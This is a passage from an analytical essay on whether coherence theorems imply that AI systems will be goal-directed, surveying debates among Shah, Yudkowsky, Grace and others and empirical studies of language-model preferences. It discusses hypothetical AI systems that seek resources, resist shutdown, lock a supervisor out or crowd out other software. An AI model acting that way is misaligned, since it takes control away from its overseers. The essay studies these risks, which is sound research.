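where β says how reliably it pursues the goal. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives exactly 0.8. The average log probability that this model assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score, which MacDermott and colleagues call maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the difference, 0.19.

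The table adds other mice. In the last column, utility may be any function of the mouse's move and the cheese's position.

| Mouse | Score for getting cheese | Score when utility can depend on its moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

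The mouse that always goes left is a useful null agent. It finds the cheese half the time by luck, and the measure correctly gives it 0. But if utility can depend on the mouse's own moves, it gets the maximum score, because we can say that it likes going left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score in this way, so they choose variables that leave out the system's actions. The mouse that avoids cheese scores highly because we can predict it perfectly by assuming that it wants to avoid cheese. They suggest that one could give it a negative score instead.

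Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that ends up in the same black hole whichever way it goes. They doubt that the theorem about goals a system can't affect covers this case, because the mouse's moves may lead to different states of equal value. But the theorem does cover it, because every policy earns the same utility. Assuming the mouse has the goal therefore predicts its moves no better than a coin toss does, so by definition the score is 0.

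A low score doesn't show that a system has no goal, since the researcher may have measured the wrong variable. Success at an easy task is weak evidence that it has one. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, the score for reaching it fell, even though the policies were still optimal. The score also covers only the situations the system encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different places.

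### The checks applied

A claim can fail a check in its popular form but pass it once we specify something in advance. The table shows what must be specified for some well-known results.

| Claim | Null agent that satisfies it | What to fix beforehand | What the claim then forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent maximises some utility function | A twitching robot | What utility may depend on | Staying put everywhere, if places have unequal rewards |
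| A shopper maximises utility | Anyone, if utility may be constant | The goods, and that more is better | Purchases that reveal a cycle |
| A person maximises expected utility | Anyone, if we may split outcomes | The list of outcomes | The common choices in Allais's problem |
| An admissible decision rule is a Bayes rule | Someone who always guesses "fair" | The losses, and how often each coin lands heads | Guessing "biased" only after tails |
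| A good regulator is a model | The caretaker who stays in bed | A range of tasks that need different information | A memory that can't distinguish evidence the tasks depend on |
| A regulator has beliefs and goals | A doorstop | What counts as success | A thermostat wired backwards |
| Whatever persists infers its surroundings | Anything with a suitable boundary that lasts | A specific model of what it expects | Behaviour that the model makes very unlikely |
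| A general agent's policy encodes a world model | None, since a rock isn't competent | The goals and the failure rate | Winning every bet about a door with a policy that reveals nothing about it |

### Objections to the checks

A claim that rules out no observations by itself may rule some out when we add another premise. "There is a key under a flowerpot somewhere in this town" is very hard to refute, because there may always be another flowerpot to lift. If we add that the town has only three flowerpots, we can test the claim by lifting all three. Similarly, "she maximises something" becomes testable when we add that she cares only about rice and beans and always wants more of both. If we test claims one at a time, we may therefore dismiss a useful part of a larger theory.

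This defence doesn't help a statement that is true by logic alone. Anything that follows from such a statement and another premise follows from the premise alone. The statement can save us work, as arithmetic does, but it can't exclude any behaviour that the premise allows. For example, adding "every policy maximises some utility function over histories" to what we know about a robot never improves our prediction of its next move.

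Some frameworks are useful without forbidding anything, like the broad definition of an agent in *Universal Intelligence*. Orseau and colleagues start from the claim that we can describe every physical system as either an agent or a device. This excludes nothing, but it lets them ask which description better explains a particular triangle, and the answer differs between triangles. MacDermott and colleagues use diagrams in which a researcher may label almost any variable a decision, and some of those decisions score 0.

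Boland concedes that people who need a model for an immediate job may not care whether anyone can test it, or even whether it is true, as long as it works. They may start to care when it fails. An engineer can replace a factory diagram that no longer helps her find faults, but if she had drawn it to fit any fault, she would have had a harder time noticing that it wasn't helping.

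## Does "AI will be goal-directed" keep one meaning through the argument?

Some writers on AI risk start from theorems about expected utility and conclude that capable AI systems will be dangerous. Their opening move is a prediction that such systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility, which Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces to "a surprisingly simple argument". Thornley notes in *There are no coherence theorems* that these writers typically go on to suggest that the systems will look goal-directed, gather power and resources, and fight attempts to shut them down. Written out in full, the argument is:

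1. Capable AI systems will avoid exploitable choices, meaning choices that leave them worse off by their own standards.
2. A system that avoids exploitable choices maximises expected utility.
3. A system that maximises expected utility pursues goals.
4. A system that pursues goals seeks resources and resists attempts to change it or switch it off, because this helps with almost any goal.
5. So capable AI systems will seek resources and resist change.

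The word "maximises" has to change meaning during the argument. In the weak sense, a system maximises if some utility function fits its behaviour, and Shah's construction supplies one for every system. In the strong sense, a system maximises if it steers the world towards certain outcomes in many different circumstances.

| Step | In the weak sense | In the strong sense |
|---|---|---|
| A system that avoids exploitable choices maximises expected utility | True, because every system does | Doesn't follow, since a robot that only twitches can't be exploited and steers nothing |
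| A system that maximises expected utility pursues goals | False of the twitching robot | True by definition |

Neither sense of "goal-directed" makes both steps of the argument true. In the weak sense, the claim about exploitable choices is also unnecessary, because every system is a maximiser without it. The argument still fails on a middle reading, in which utility depends on a fixed list of items, because Thornley's agent with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album avoids exploitation without fitting any such utility function.

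### What Shah denied

Shah concluded in 2018 that we can't infer goals from the fact that the expected-utility description fits, since it fits his twitching robot too.

Shah argued that the robot could contain an excellent forecaster, able to predict how the world would develop and work out how to change it, whose output never reached the motors. This was his reply to the objection that the robot is stupid and the argument concerns intelligent systems. He granted that nobody would build such a robot, but an argument that relies on this rests on facts about the people who build machines, not on the theorems.

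The distinction between the two senses also matters for a related worry, that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. If utility depends on whole histories, a slight error could be scoring 1 instead of 0 for one history in which you stub your toe, and the only harm would be a sore toe. The worry makes sense when the error concerns something broad, such as whether people care if their experiences are real, and the system pursues its mistaken version everywhere. Shah did expect that a system containing an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

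He later gave another reason to think the theorem contributes little. An AI that could foresee everything would presumably be no safer than one that had to gamble, so the argument should still work in a world without chance. In that world, most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms have nothing to apply to, and the main remaining requirement is that preferences don't run in a circle. Suppose an AI compares three futures: we switch it off tonight, we leave it running, or it seizes a power station. Without ties, there are eight possible patterns of pairwise preference. Two are circles and six are rankings, and each future comes first in two of the rankings. Ruling out circles therefore doesn't help us predict which future the AI would choose.

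Some readers took Shah to be saying that AI isn't dangerous. A year later, he endorsed a colleague's description of the post as constraining which arguments are valid. The arguments for AI risk might be right, he wrote, but they rest on intuitions, not provable theorems. He thought people would probably build goal-directed agents.

In 2021 Shah explained that he thought the missing premise was usually the assumption that an agent cares about things, and that those things are fairly simple. He accepts the rest of the argument if we start from that assumption, but he objects to deriving the caring from the intelligence. He noted that one well-known talk does mention that the AI has been programmed with "objects of concern", but a listener could easily miss that this is an assumption. Shah thought the assumption was probably fine on balance, though not obvious. He wasn't sure, for example, that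 it described expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, or GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text.

### Wanting something first

Yudkowsky's own exposition, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which he wrote in 2017, begins with agents who already want something. In one of its examples, a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1,000,000 and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved two more lives and had $900,000 left over. Yudkowsky argues that either Robert spends as though every life had the same price, or he could save more lives with the same money. (The result is only approximate when a purchase is too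 large for what remains of the budget.)

The requirement that Robert avoid waste has content, because he can fail to meet it. But whether he fails depends on what we assume he wants. If his only wish is to buy that transplant on that day, he has wasted nothing. Yudkowsky writes that the theorem doesn't settle which things to value or how much to value them.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, reads Yudkowsky as arguing only that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right way to model it. She agreed with Shah that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour, and that without further constraints the claim that goal-directed agents maximise expected utility is vacuous. But she doubted that Yudkowsky had meant the stronger claim Shah was refuting. Shah thought this hardly mattered, since readers came away with the stronger claim.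 A year after publishing his post, he wrote that the post would have been extremely useful to him a little over two years earlier.

Kosoy also gave her own reason to expect strong goal-directedness. She argued that protecting ourselves from dangerous AI will require systems that can make sophisticated long-term plans for the physical world, and she regards that ability as goal-directedness almost by definition. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it finds routes for people to follow and doesn't gather resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a model its makers gave it, while a general system has to build its own model of the world from very little, and any sophisticated model implies that resources are useful. She also didn't think it would be much safer for a person to carry out the plans, since someone who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is only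 an extension of the machine.

Kosoy's reply shows that a general planner would know that resources help, but not that it would try to get them. Shah's well-informed twitching robot illustrates this gap. To close it, we have to assume that the system chooses its plans for their outcomes.

Wentworth, by contrast, complained that critics keep attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which doesn't appear in Yudkowsky's essay. He described the more relevant results as showing that a system either acts like an expected utility maximiser under some probabilistic model or throws away resources it could have kept without giving anything up. We infer its preferences from what it spends resources to obtain. He called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour can be rationalised as maximising expected utility, because this is true only if we choose a trivial notion of resources or outcomes.

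His example was a bacterium swimming in search of food, which has to use its limited energy efficiently. If we count energy as the resource, the theorems have implications that could turn out to be wrong. For instance, if the bacterium burned energy on detours that never brought it more food, we would learn something about bacteria or the theorems.

Shah accepted nearly all of this. He wrote that for any particular system, it is often easy to see what counts as a limited resource, and then the theorems have content. He objected to the abstract argument, in which we know nothing about the system except that it is intelligent. Wentworth called this a fair answer and thought the two basically agreed, but he worried that many readers now believed useful applications were much rarer than they are.

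Their agreement creates a problem for the original argument. Wentworth points out that the theorems don't establish that suitable resources exist, so this has to be assumed. He thinks the case for the assumption is strong, because almost any agent that has a large effect on the world will find some things useful for many purposes. But that is very close to the claim that capable systems seek resources, which was the argument's intended conclusion. The assumption is weaker in one respect, because a bacterium can avoid wasting energy without trying to acquire all the energy in the pond.

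### When the description is useful

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez granted Shah that every object perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly the effects it has. But he argued that if it is a *good idea* for you to model something as a maximiser, it will seem goal-directed to you. This changes the question from whether a utility function fits to whether using it is helpful, much as Dennett did with the intentional stance.

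Shah thought this was a reasonable account of what we mean by a goal, but that it proved too much as an argument for AI risk. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by supposing that the machine is trying to do something, but that gives them no reason to worry that it will take over the world. We could reply that an engineer can predict the laptop better without assuming a goal, and that the interesting cases are systems that even an engineer predicts best by assuming one. That test is more demanding, but we would still have to apply it to each system, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a system will pass.

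David Krueger, who co-wrote the reward modelling paper that contained an early version of Shah's construction, appealed to complexity instead. He called Shah's thesis correct and highly valuable, but thought that physical limits would restore much of the original argument. A policy with no pattern needs a separate entry for every history, and 300 yes-or-no observations allow about 2 × 10^90 histories, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any system we can build must therefore be far more orderly than a typical policy, and Krueger suspected that this kind of order pushes systems towards caring about states of the world.

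He compared this to Yudkowsky's analogy of an agent that understands mathematics perfectly except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent would be much harder to build than one that gets every sum right, because the mistake conflicts with everything else it knows. Shah answered that this is a good reason to expect consistent beliefs, but that goals are quite different from beliefs. Krueger agreed that it was only an analogy but still found it compelling.

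Limiting complexity excludes the enormous lookup tables, which are nearly all of the conceivable policies, but not the twitching robot, whose policy is short. Krueger made the stronger suggestion that real, general intelligence *requires* goal-directed behaviour, given the limits of the physical world. He presented this as something he would like to be able to say, and thought any disagreement with Shah was probably about how far a system can depart from goal-directedness before its performance suffers.

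### A push in one direction

Krueger's question about degree is also central to Grace's reply. She points out that Shah's argument concerns logical implication, whereas we want to know how likely an AI system is to pursue goals. Coherent agents can behave in any way at all, but the pressure to be coherent may still make some kinds of behaviour more common.

Because she judges coherence by an agent's actual motives, she also expects some agents to change even though their behaviour looks coherent. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same now, but we should expect the second couple to settle the matter eventually and drive off. Similarly, a creature that twitches because its urges conflict may change once it notices the conflict,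 while a creature that wanted to twitch would carry on.

In another of Grace's examples, a creature is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. A trader could buy red balls from it for ten and sell them back for fifteen, gaining five blue balls each time. Grace expects the creature to settle on a single price, such as twelve, and thinks it far less likely to start caring about one peculiar sequence of trades. With a single price, it would want much the same things as before but waste less in getting them. She compares wasteful agents to a company that rotates between three chief executives who disagree about everything and keep undoing one another's work. An agent's own efforts, the people or processes that made it, or competition from more efficient agents could push it to waste less.

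AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary that Grace wrote after the discussion, lists what has to be true for an agent to correct its own inconsistent preferences. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it is spread over many preferences. It must stand to lose enough to make the problem a priority. It must treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money this way is fine because every trade along the way was good. And it must be able to alter its own preferences. The summary adds that, for all we know, the pressure to change is so weak that it often makes no difference.

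Grace distinguished "weakly" having goals from "strongly" having them. An agent weakly has goals if it has a drive towards something, at least sometimes. This is a stricter condition than the weak sense of "maximises", which a rock satisfies. Shah agreed that the argument makes sense for agents that already have such a drive. Both thought the pressure probably vanishes for agents with no goals at all, and neither knew how strong it is for other agents.

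If Grace is right that reformed agents end up resembling their former selves, the pressure strengthens the preferences they already had. An assistant that cares, a little inconsistently, about staying within its instructions might come to care about that more consistently. Grace expects AI systems with anything like preferences to start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, which may be right but is a guess about how people will train them.

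Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had a more basic objection to the claim that agents reform into maximisers. He didn't know what it meant, and didn't think anyone else did, though he wasn't saying it was false. Shah had shown that a definition of "maximiser" based on behaviour covers everything. Grace proposed looking at preferences inside the agent instead, but she didn't say what they are, except to suggest in a footnote that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That definition is also based on behaviour.

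He compared utility with the health points in computer games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about these games, for example that more points are always better. People also die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points, or that the theorems help us understand health better.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that it would be a great advance if we could prove that doctors sorting patients by urgency do best when they act as though everybody had health points. Ngo agreed that such a system might help with the sorting, but he worried about people who would then design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. To design a liver, we need to know about cells and metabolism, and to understand an AI system's goals, we probably need to know about its concepts, instincts and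 desires.

The comparison counts against precise predictions more than rough ones. We can tell that the couple in the second car are in conflict without a theory of what preferences are, and we can expect them to drive off. We couldn't say what they would do if their preferences were more subtly inconsistent. So far, Grace's argument supports a tendency of unknown strength, in systems that we can't yet identify except by watching them.

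### Training that grades results

Yudkowsky more recently wrote that Shah's post seemed to miss the original argument completely. If an AI learns by trial and error in an environment that grades later outcomes, policies that go in circles will get worse grades, so training will remove them. Evolution also selects against such behavior, which is why most animals behave in daily life as though their desires were ranked. An agent could in principle value circular trades for their own sake, and Shah's utility function would describe it perfectly, but training would remove that preference too.

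For example, suppose a company trains packing robots and grades them on how many parcels they have packed by the end of an eight-hour shift. One robot takes four minutes per parcel and packs 120. Another walks a pointless loop before each parcel, which takes an extra minute, and packs 96. Training will favour the robot that skips the loop, whatever utility function we could write for the other one.

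This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that real AI systems are likely to resemble the twitching robot, but it depends on what the company grades. If the company gave points for walking a painted route that included the loop, the loop would stay. A habit that doesn't lower the score, such as blinking a light while packing, would also survive. A robot that cares about parcels above all else may pack exactly as many as one that cares about parcels but won't lock the supervisor out of the building, as long as locking people out never raises the score in training.

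Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had supplied one half of an argument that needs two. In his reformulation:

- Part 1: Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that has to be filled in.
- Part 2: If outcomes are what matters to it, then a highly competent agent will seek resources, protect itself and so on.

On this view, Shah's point is only that Part 2 is not enough. A maximally competent agent could want to avoid all planning and act at random, and satisfying that desire wouldn't lead it to gather resources. Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky's remarks about training as a legitimate way to fill the blank in Part 1. Developers already train systems by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, and he expects this to select for agents that are good at achieving results. Other possible reasons include competition between developers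 and one careless developer building such an agent anyway. Byrnes thinks the discussion should centre on these reasons, since each has counterarguments.

Byrnes thinks we should strongly expect powerful future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no airtight theorem shows this, and he considers the gap important for anyone trying to build a safe system. He suspects that Yudkowsky has tended to assume Part 1 without arguing for it.

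The participants also disagreed about what "coherence arguments" means. One held that the term covers a wide family of arguments, including the one about training, so the title of Shah's post is false and has misled people. Byrnes answered that the term has normally meant arguments about agents who do well by their own preferences, whatever those are. If we redefine a coherent agent as one that is effective at bringing about future outcomes, we can derive goal-directedness from coherence, but the derivation is partly circular. Under either definition, we still need evidence about training to show that a particular system will care about outcomes.

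To show that Part 1 can fail, Byrnes imagined a pretend stock market in a class of teenagers who don't care about ending the lesson with lots of fake money. They want the ticker to show their favourite funny numbers. Prices would be absurd, and nobody would bother to take the easy profits. Another commenter replied that these students would soon run out of money, after which traders with coherent strategies would dominate the market. This is Grace's point about competition, and it is right provided that some of the students want the money and the game lasts long enough.

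A system might even gain resources without having them as a goal. Another commenter on Shah's post described how a chess program that learns from its own games could end up shutting down other software. Searching many lines of play uses up memory, and when a computer runs out, its operating system may close other programs. The chess program then has more memory, searches further and wins more often, so training reinforces searching widely at the start. The program never represents the other software. The example is hypothetical, but each step is ordinary, and grading the program's games would be enough to produce a small version of the feared outcome.

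### The argument with the missing premise

Shah now grants that the argument holds for agents that already care about fairly simple things, that agents with faint goals face some pressure to pursue them more consistently, and that reinforcement learning with large neural networks is likely, though not beyond reasonable doubt, to produce strongly goal-directed systems. Grace grants that coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directedness. Kosoy and Wentworth grant that the theorems have little content until we add assumptions about goals or resources. Yudkowsky hasn't withdrawn anything, but he now supports his conclusion with a claim about training, which could be true or false of particular systems. Ngo's objection still stands, because none of the others has defined what it means for a real system to have a utility function inside it.

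We can restate the argument so that "goal-directed" has the strong sense throughout:

1. Developers will keep training AI systems on long tasks and grading them mainly by results.
2. This training will tend to produce systems that steer towards certain outcomes in many circumstances and care about little else.
3. The more capable such a system is, the less it will waste, so we can treat it roughly as maximising the expected value of a utility function over outcomes.
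4. For most such functions, it helps to have more resources and to stay in operation.
5. So capable systems will tend to seek resources and resist attempts to change them or switch them off.

The original argument started with avoiding waste, which now comes third. The theorems help with that step, subject to Thornley's doubts about completeness, and Turner's results support the claim about resources in the settings he studied. The theorems and Turner's results apply only if the claims about developers and training are true.

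Developers have a clear reason to grade results. A bank learns every evening how much a trading program has earned, but it may take years to learn that one of the trades was illegal. Developers could still grade some of the steps too, and customers may insist on it, since few would want a trading program that breaks the law for them. Tasks can also be narrow. A chess program that considers only legal moves can beat every human player without having any preferences about the world outside the board.

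The claim that trained systems will care about *little else* is the hardest to support. Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution suggests that selection produces creatures with fairly consistent desires, and this fits most animals. But evolution also produced people, and many of them will keep a promise that costs them money, even though their desires are consistent enough for everyday choices such as shopping.

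## Do measurements show that AI systems have utility functions?

Every language model fits some utility function over complete histories, so we learn nothing about a model by finding one. Since 2025, researchers have run tests that a model can fail. They first write down a list of outcomes, then fit a utility function to some of the model's choices and use it to predict the others. The predictions are good when models choose between stated outcomes. There is much less evidence that models work towards the outcomes they choose.

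### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 language models two events at a time and asked which the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order. By default, they asked about roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

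They then fitted a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one asking to the next. It follows a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a mug 84% of the time and the mug over a pen 84% of the time. If all three utilities vary equally, the model should pick the kayak over the pen 98% of the time, even if nobody has asked it about that pair. If it picked the pen half the time, that would count against its having a utility function of this kind.

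Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the preferences of GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. On pairs of options left out of the fitting, these utilities predicted the preferred option 92.0% of the time. The same procedure gave 50.3% for a program that answers at random. Accuracy tended to be higher for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled, compared with a quarter for a chooser that settles each pair by one coin toss.

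A random chooser is an easy null agent to beat. A program that always picks the description that comes first alphabetically would pass both tests almost perfectly. It would probably fail another of the paper's tests, which compares a model's utility for a lottery with the average utility of the prizes, because a lottery's place in the alphabet has nothing to do with its odds. The gap between these two utilities shrank as models became more capable, so this result rules out more null agents than the accuracy figures do.

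Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. How impressive these figures are depends on the number of options, since guessing among ten paintings would succeed 10% of the time.

The most widely quoted result in "Utility Engineering" is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The rate comes from fitting a curve, *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, to the utility of saving *N* people from each country. If *a* is the same for both countries, a ten-to-one rate requires *b* to differ by only 2.3 × *a*. When a model's utility hardly depends on the number of people, *a* is small, and a slight preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate.

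This is good evidence for the middle reading of "maximises", in which utility depends on a fixed list of items. Mazeika and colleagues go further and conclude that models have "value systems" that guide what they do. That conclusion needs evidence from outside the questionnaire.

### Reordering the options

Some models answer "A" to certain questions whichever option is listed first. GPT-4o tended to favour "A" when it had no clear preference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Critics objected that the order of the options sometimes affected the answer more than their content did. One critic suggested treating the favoured position as an outcome and estimating how many lives it was worth to the model.

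Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the two options, so a model that always answers "A" counts as choosing each option half the time. They interpret always answering "A" as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow it. Their evidence is that averaging makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. This is reasonable, since two outcomes that are truly tied should be chosen about equally often over a third.

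But the model may have a preferential gap instead, like Thornley's agent with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If so, it might keep answering "A" in both orders after we added a dollar to one option, and the fitted utilities would misdescribe the model's preferences.

They also reworded the questions, changed the labels, translated everything into six other languages and placed the questions in the middle of programming work. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities measured under these variations were highly correlated.

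### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a more demanding null model than a coin toss. They gave seven open-weight models four sets of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and whom a runaway car should sacrifice.

If each item has one fixed score, and every score gets the same kind of random noise, choices must obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found larger violations than chance would produce in nearly every combination of model and task. They still found significant violations when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

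This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, which lets some utilities vary more than others. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1 and a mug has a mean of 0, both with hardly any spread, while a lottery ticket has a mean of −1 and a spread of 2. The kayak then beats the mug almost every time but beats the ticket only 84% of the time, which breaks the rule.

A cycle of majority choices would refute it, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give one example, in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. However, their main statistic measures how far choices fall short of the 80% in examples like the one above, and doesn't count cycles.

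They propose that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. If it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. This theory has content too, because no mixture of rankings can push all three rates above two-thirds. A model that always made those three choices would refute it, however many rankings we allowed.

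The number of rankings that Chawla and colleagues inferred, weighted by how often the model used each one, ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. On the car dilemmas, it was one for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Since more rankings can fit more data, the researchers also checked predictions on pairs left out of the fitting. Using a mixture of rankings clearly improved predictions for half-lives and the car dilemmas, but improved them little or not at all for jokes and cities.

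They describe the models as a "parliament of thoughts" with plural values, but some models also needed several rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order. One of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings put Denver third among American cities and another put it 41st, when it is 19th. Needing several rankings can therefore be a sign of confusion rather than plural values.

Results from tests with budgets are similarly mixed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, divide budgets between two goods. It averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on Afriat's index and did better than people in comparable experiments. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models with simulated random choosers, as Selten's index does, and all four scored significantly higher.

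But *Revealed Rationality* also reports that telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about economic content, though economically irrelevant features also affected their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. A utility function fitted under one prompt may therefore not predict the model's choices under another.

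Developers also use language models to estimate what other people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. Answers of $300 for a bicycle and $200 for a scooter imply that the person would accept the scooter and $100 in exchange for the bicycle. The researchers concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers. The inconsistency is in how the models describe a person, so it doesn't tell us whether they have preferences of their own.

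### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the fitted utilities predict anything besides answers to the questionnaire. They used seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced choices, and the utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

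They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the model had ranked this outcome high, and in the other, low. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without knowing which prompt had produced each.

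| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks high | A prize it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from the null baseline of 50%. It should have been well above 50% if the models had been working towards the outcomes they preferred. When the models were urged to do well, they wrote better and the judges could tell, so the test could detect a difference in effort.

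A model might have preferences and still work equally hard for causes it likes and dislikes, because developers train models to be helpful. A good translator does the same for her clients, even if she cares which of them succeed. Models did do worse work when the prizes were harmful, but Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid. They also report that Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

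So the fitted utilities predict some behaviour besides the forced choices, but the experiment is evidence against goal-directedness in the strong sense, at least for these models and outcomes. A model may have a stable ranking of outcomes without doing anything to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

### Pursuing a goal in the prompt

Other researchers give a model a goal and measure how fully it uses its abilities to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a group that includes Shah, define

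goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − random result).

A random chooser scores 0, and a model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, by contrast, doesn't separate a model's abilities from how fully it uses them.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated heights when that was its only task, then used that accuracy to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. If random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the model's measuring skill should allow 17, and its towers average 16, it scores 0.5.

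They tested eight models in the spring of 2025. Most scored below 1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. A common reason was that models took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

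The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. But the method relies on the researchers knowing which abilities a task needs and on the model identifying how to combine them. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this approach might handle their example of a stone that can't move. The stone's best possible performance is no better than random, so the formula divides by zero and gives no score.

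A high score would show that a model pursues what it is told to pursue in this small world of blocks. This is closer to the strong sense than consistent questionnaire answers are, but the goal comes from the prompt. Everitt and colleagues didn't test for goals acquired in training. They note that training a model to finish quickly may make it stop measuring early, so a low score could reflect a competing goal.

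*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines agents' internal activity as well as their behaviour. It uses probes, simple programs that read information from this activity, to recover what an agent represents about its surroundings and its planned moves. Researchers can then check whether the agent's moves fit what it represents about its surroundings, which helps to distinguish an agent that isn't trying from one that is mistaken.

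### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

When AI systems fail, they may be pursuing the wrong goal or just behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to measure which is more common. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

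Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. As Qwen3 models grew, that share fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. They infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

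This kind of coherence has little to do with consistent preferences. Tom might pay to trade his fruit in a circle every time we ask, so his answers would have no variance even though his preferences are inconsistent. Someone who likes two holidays equally may toss a coin between them without violating any axiom of expected utility. So no value of error-incoherence would show whether a model has a utility function.

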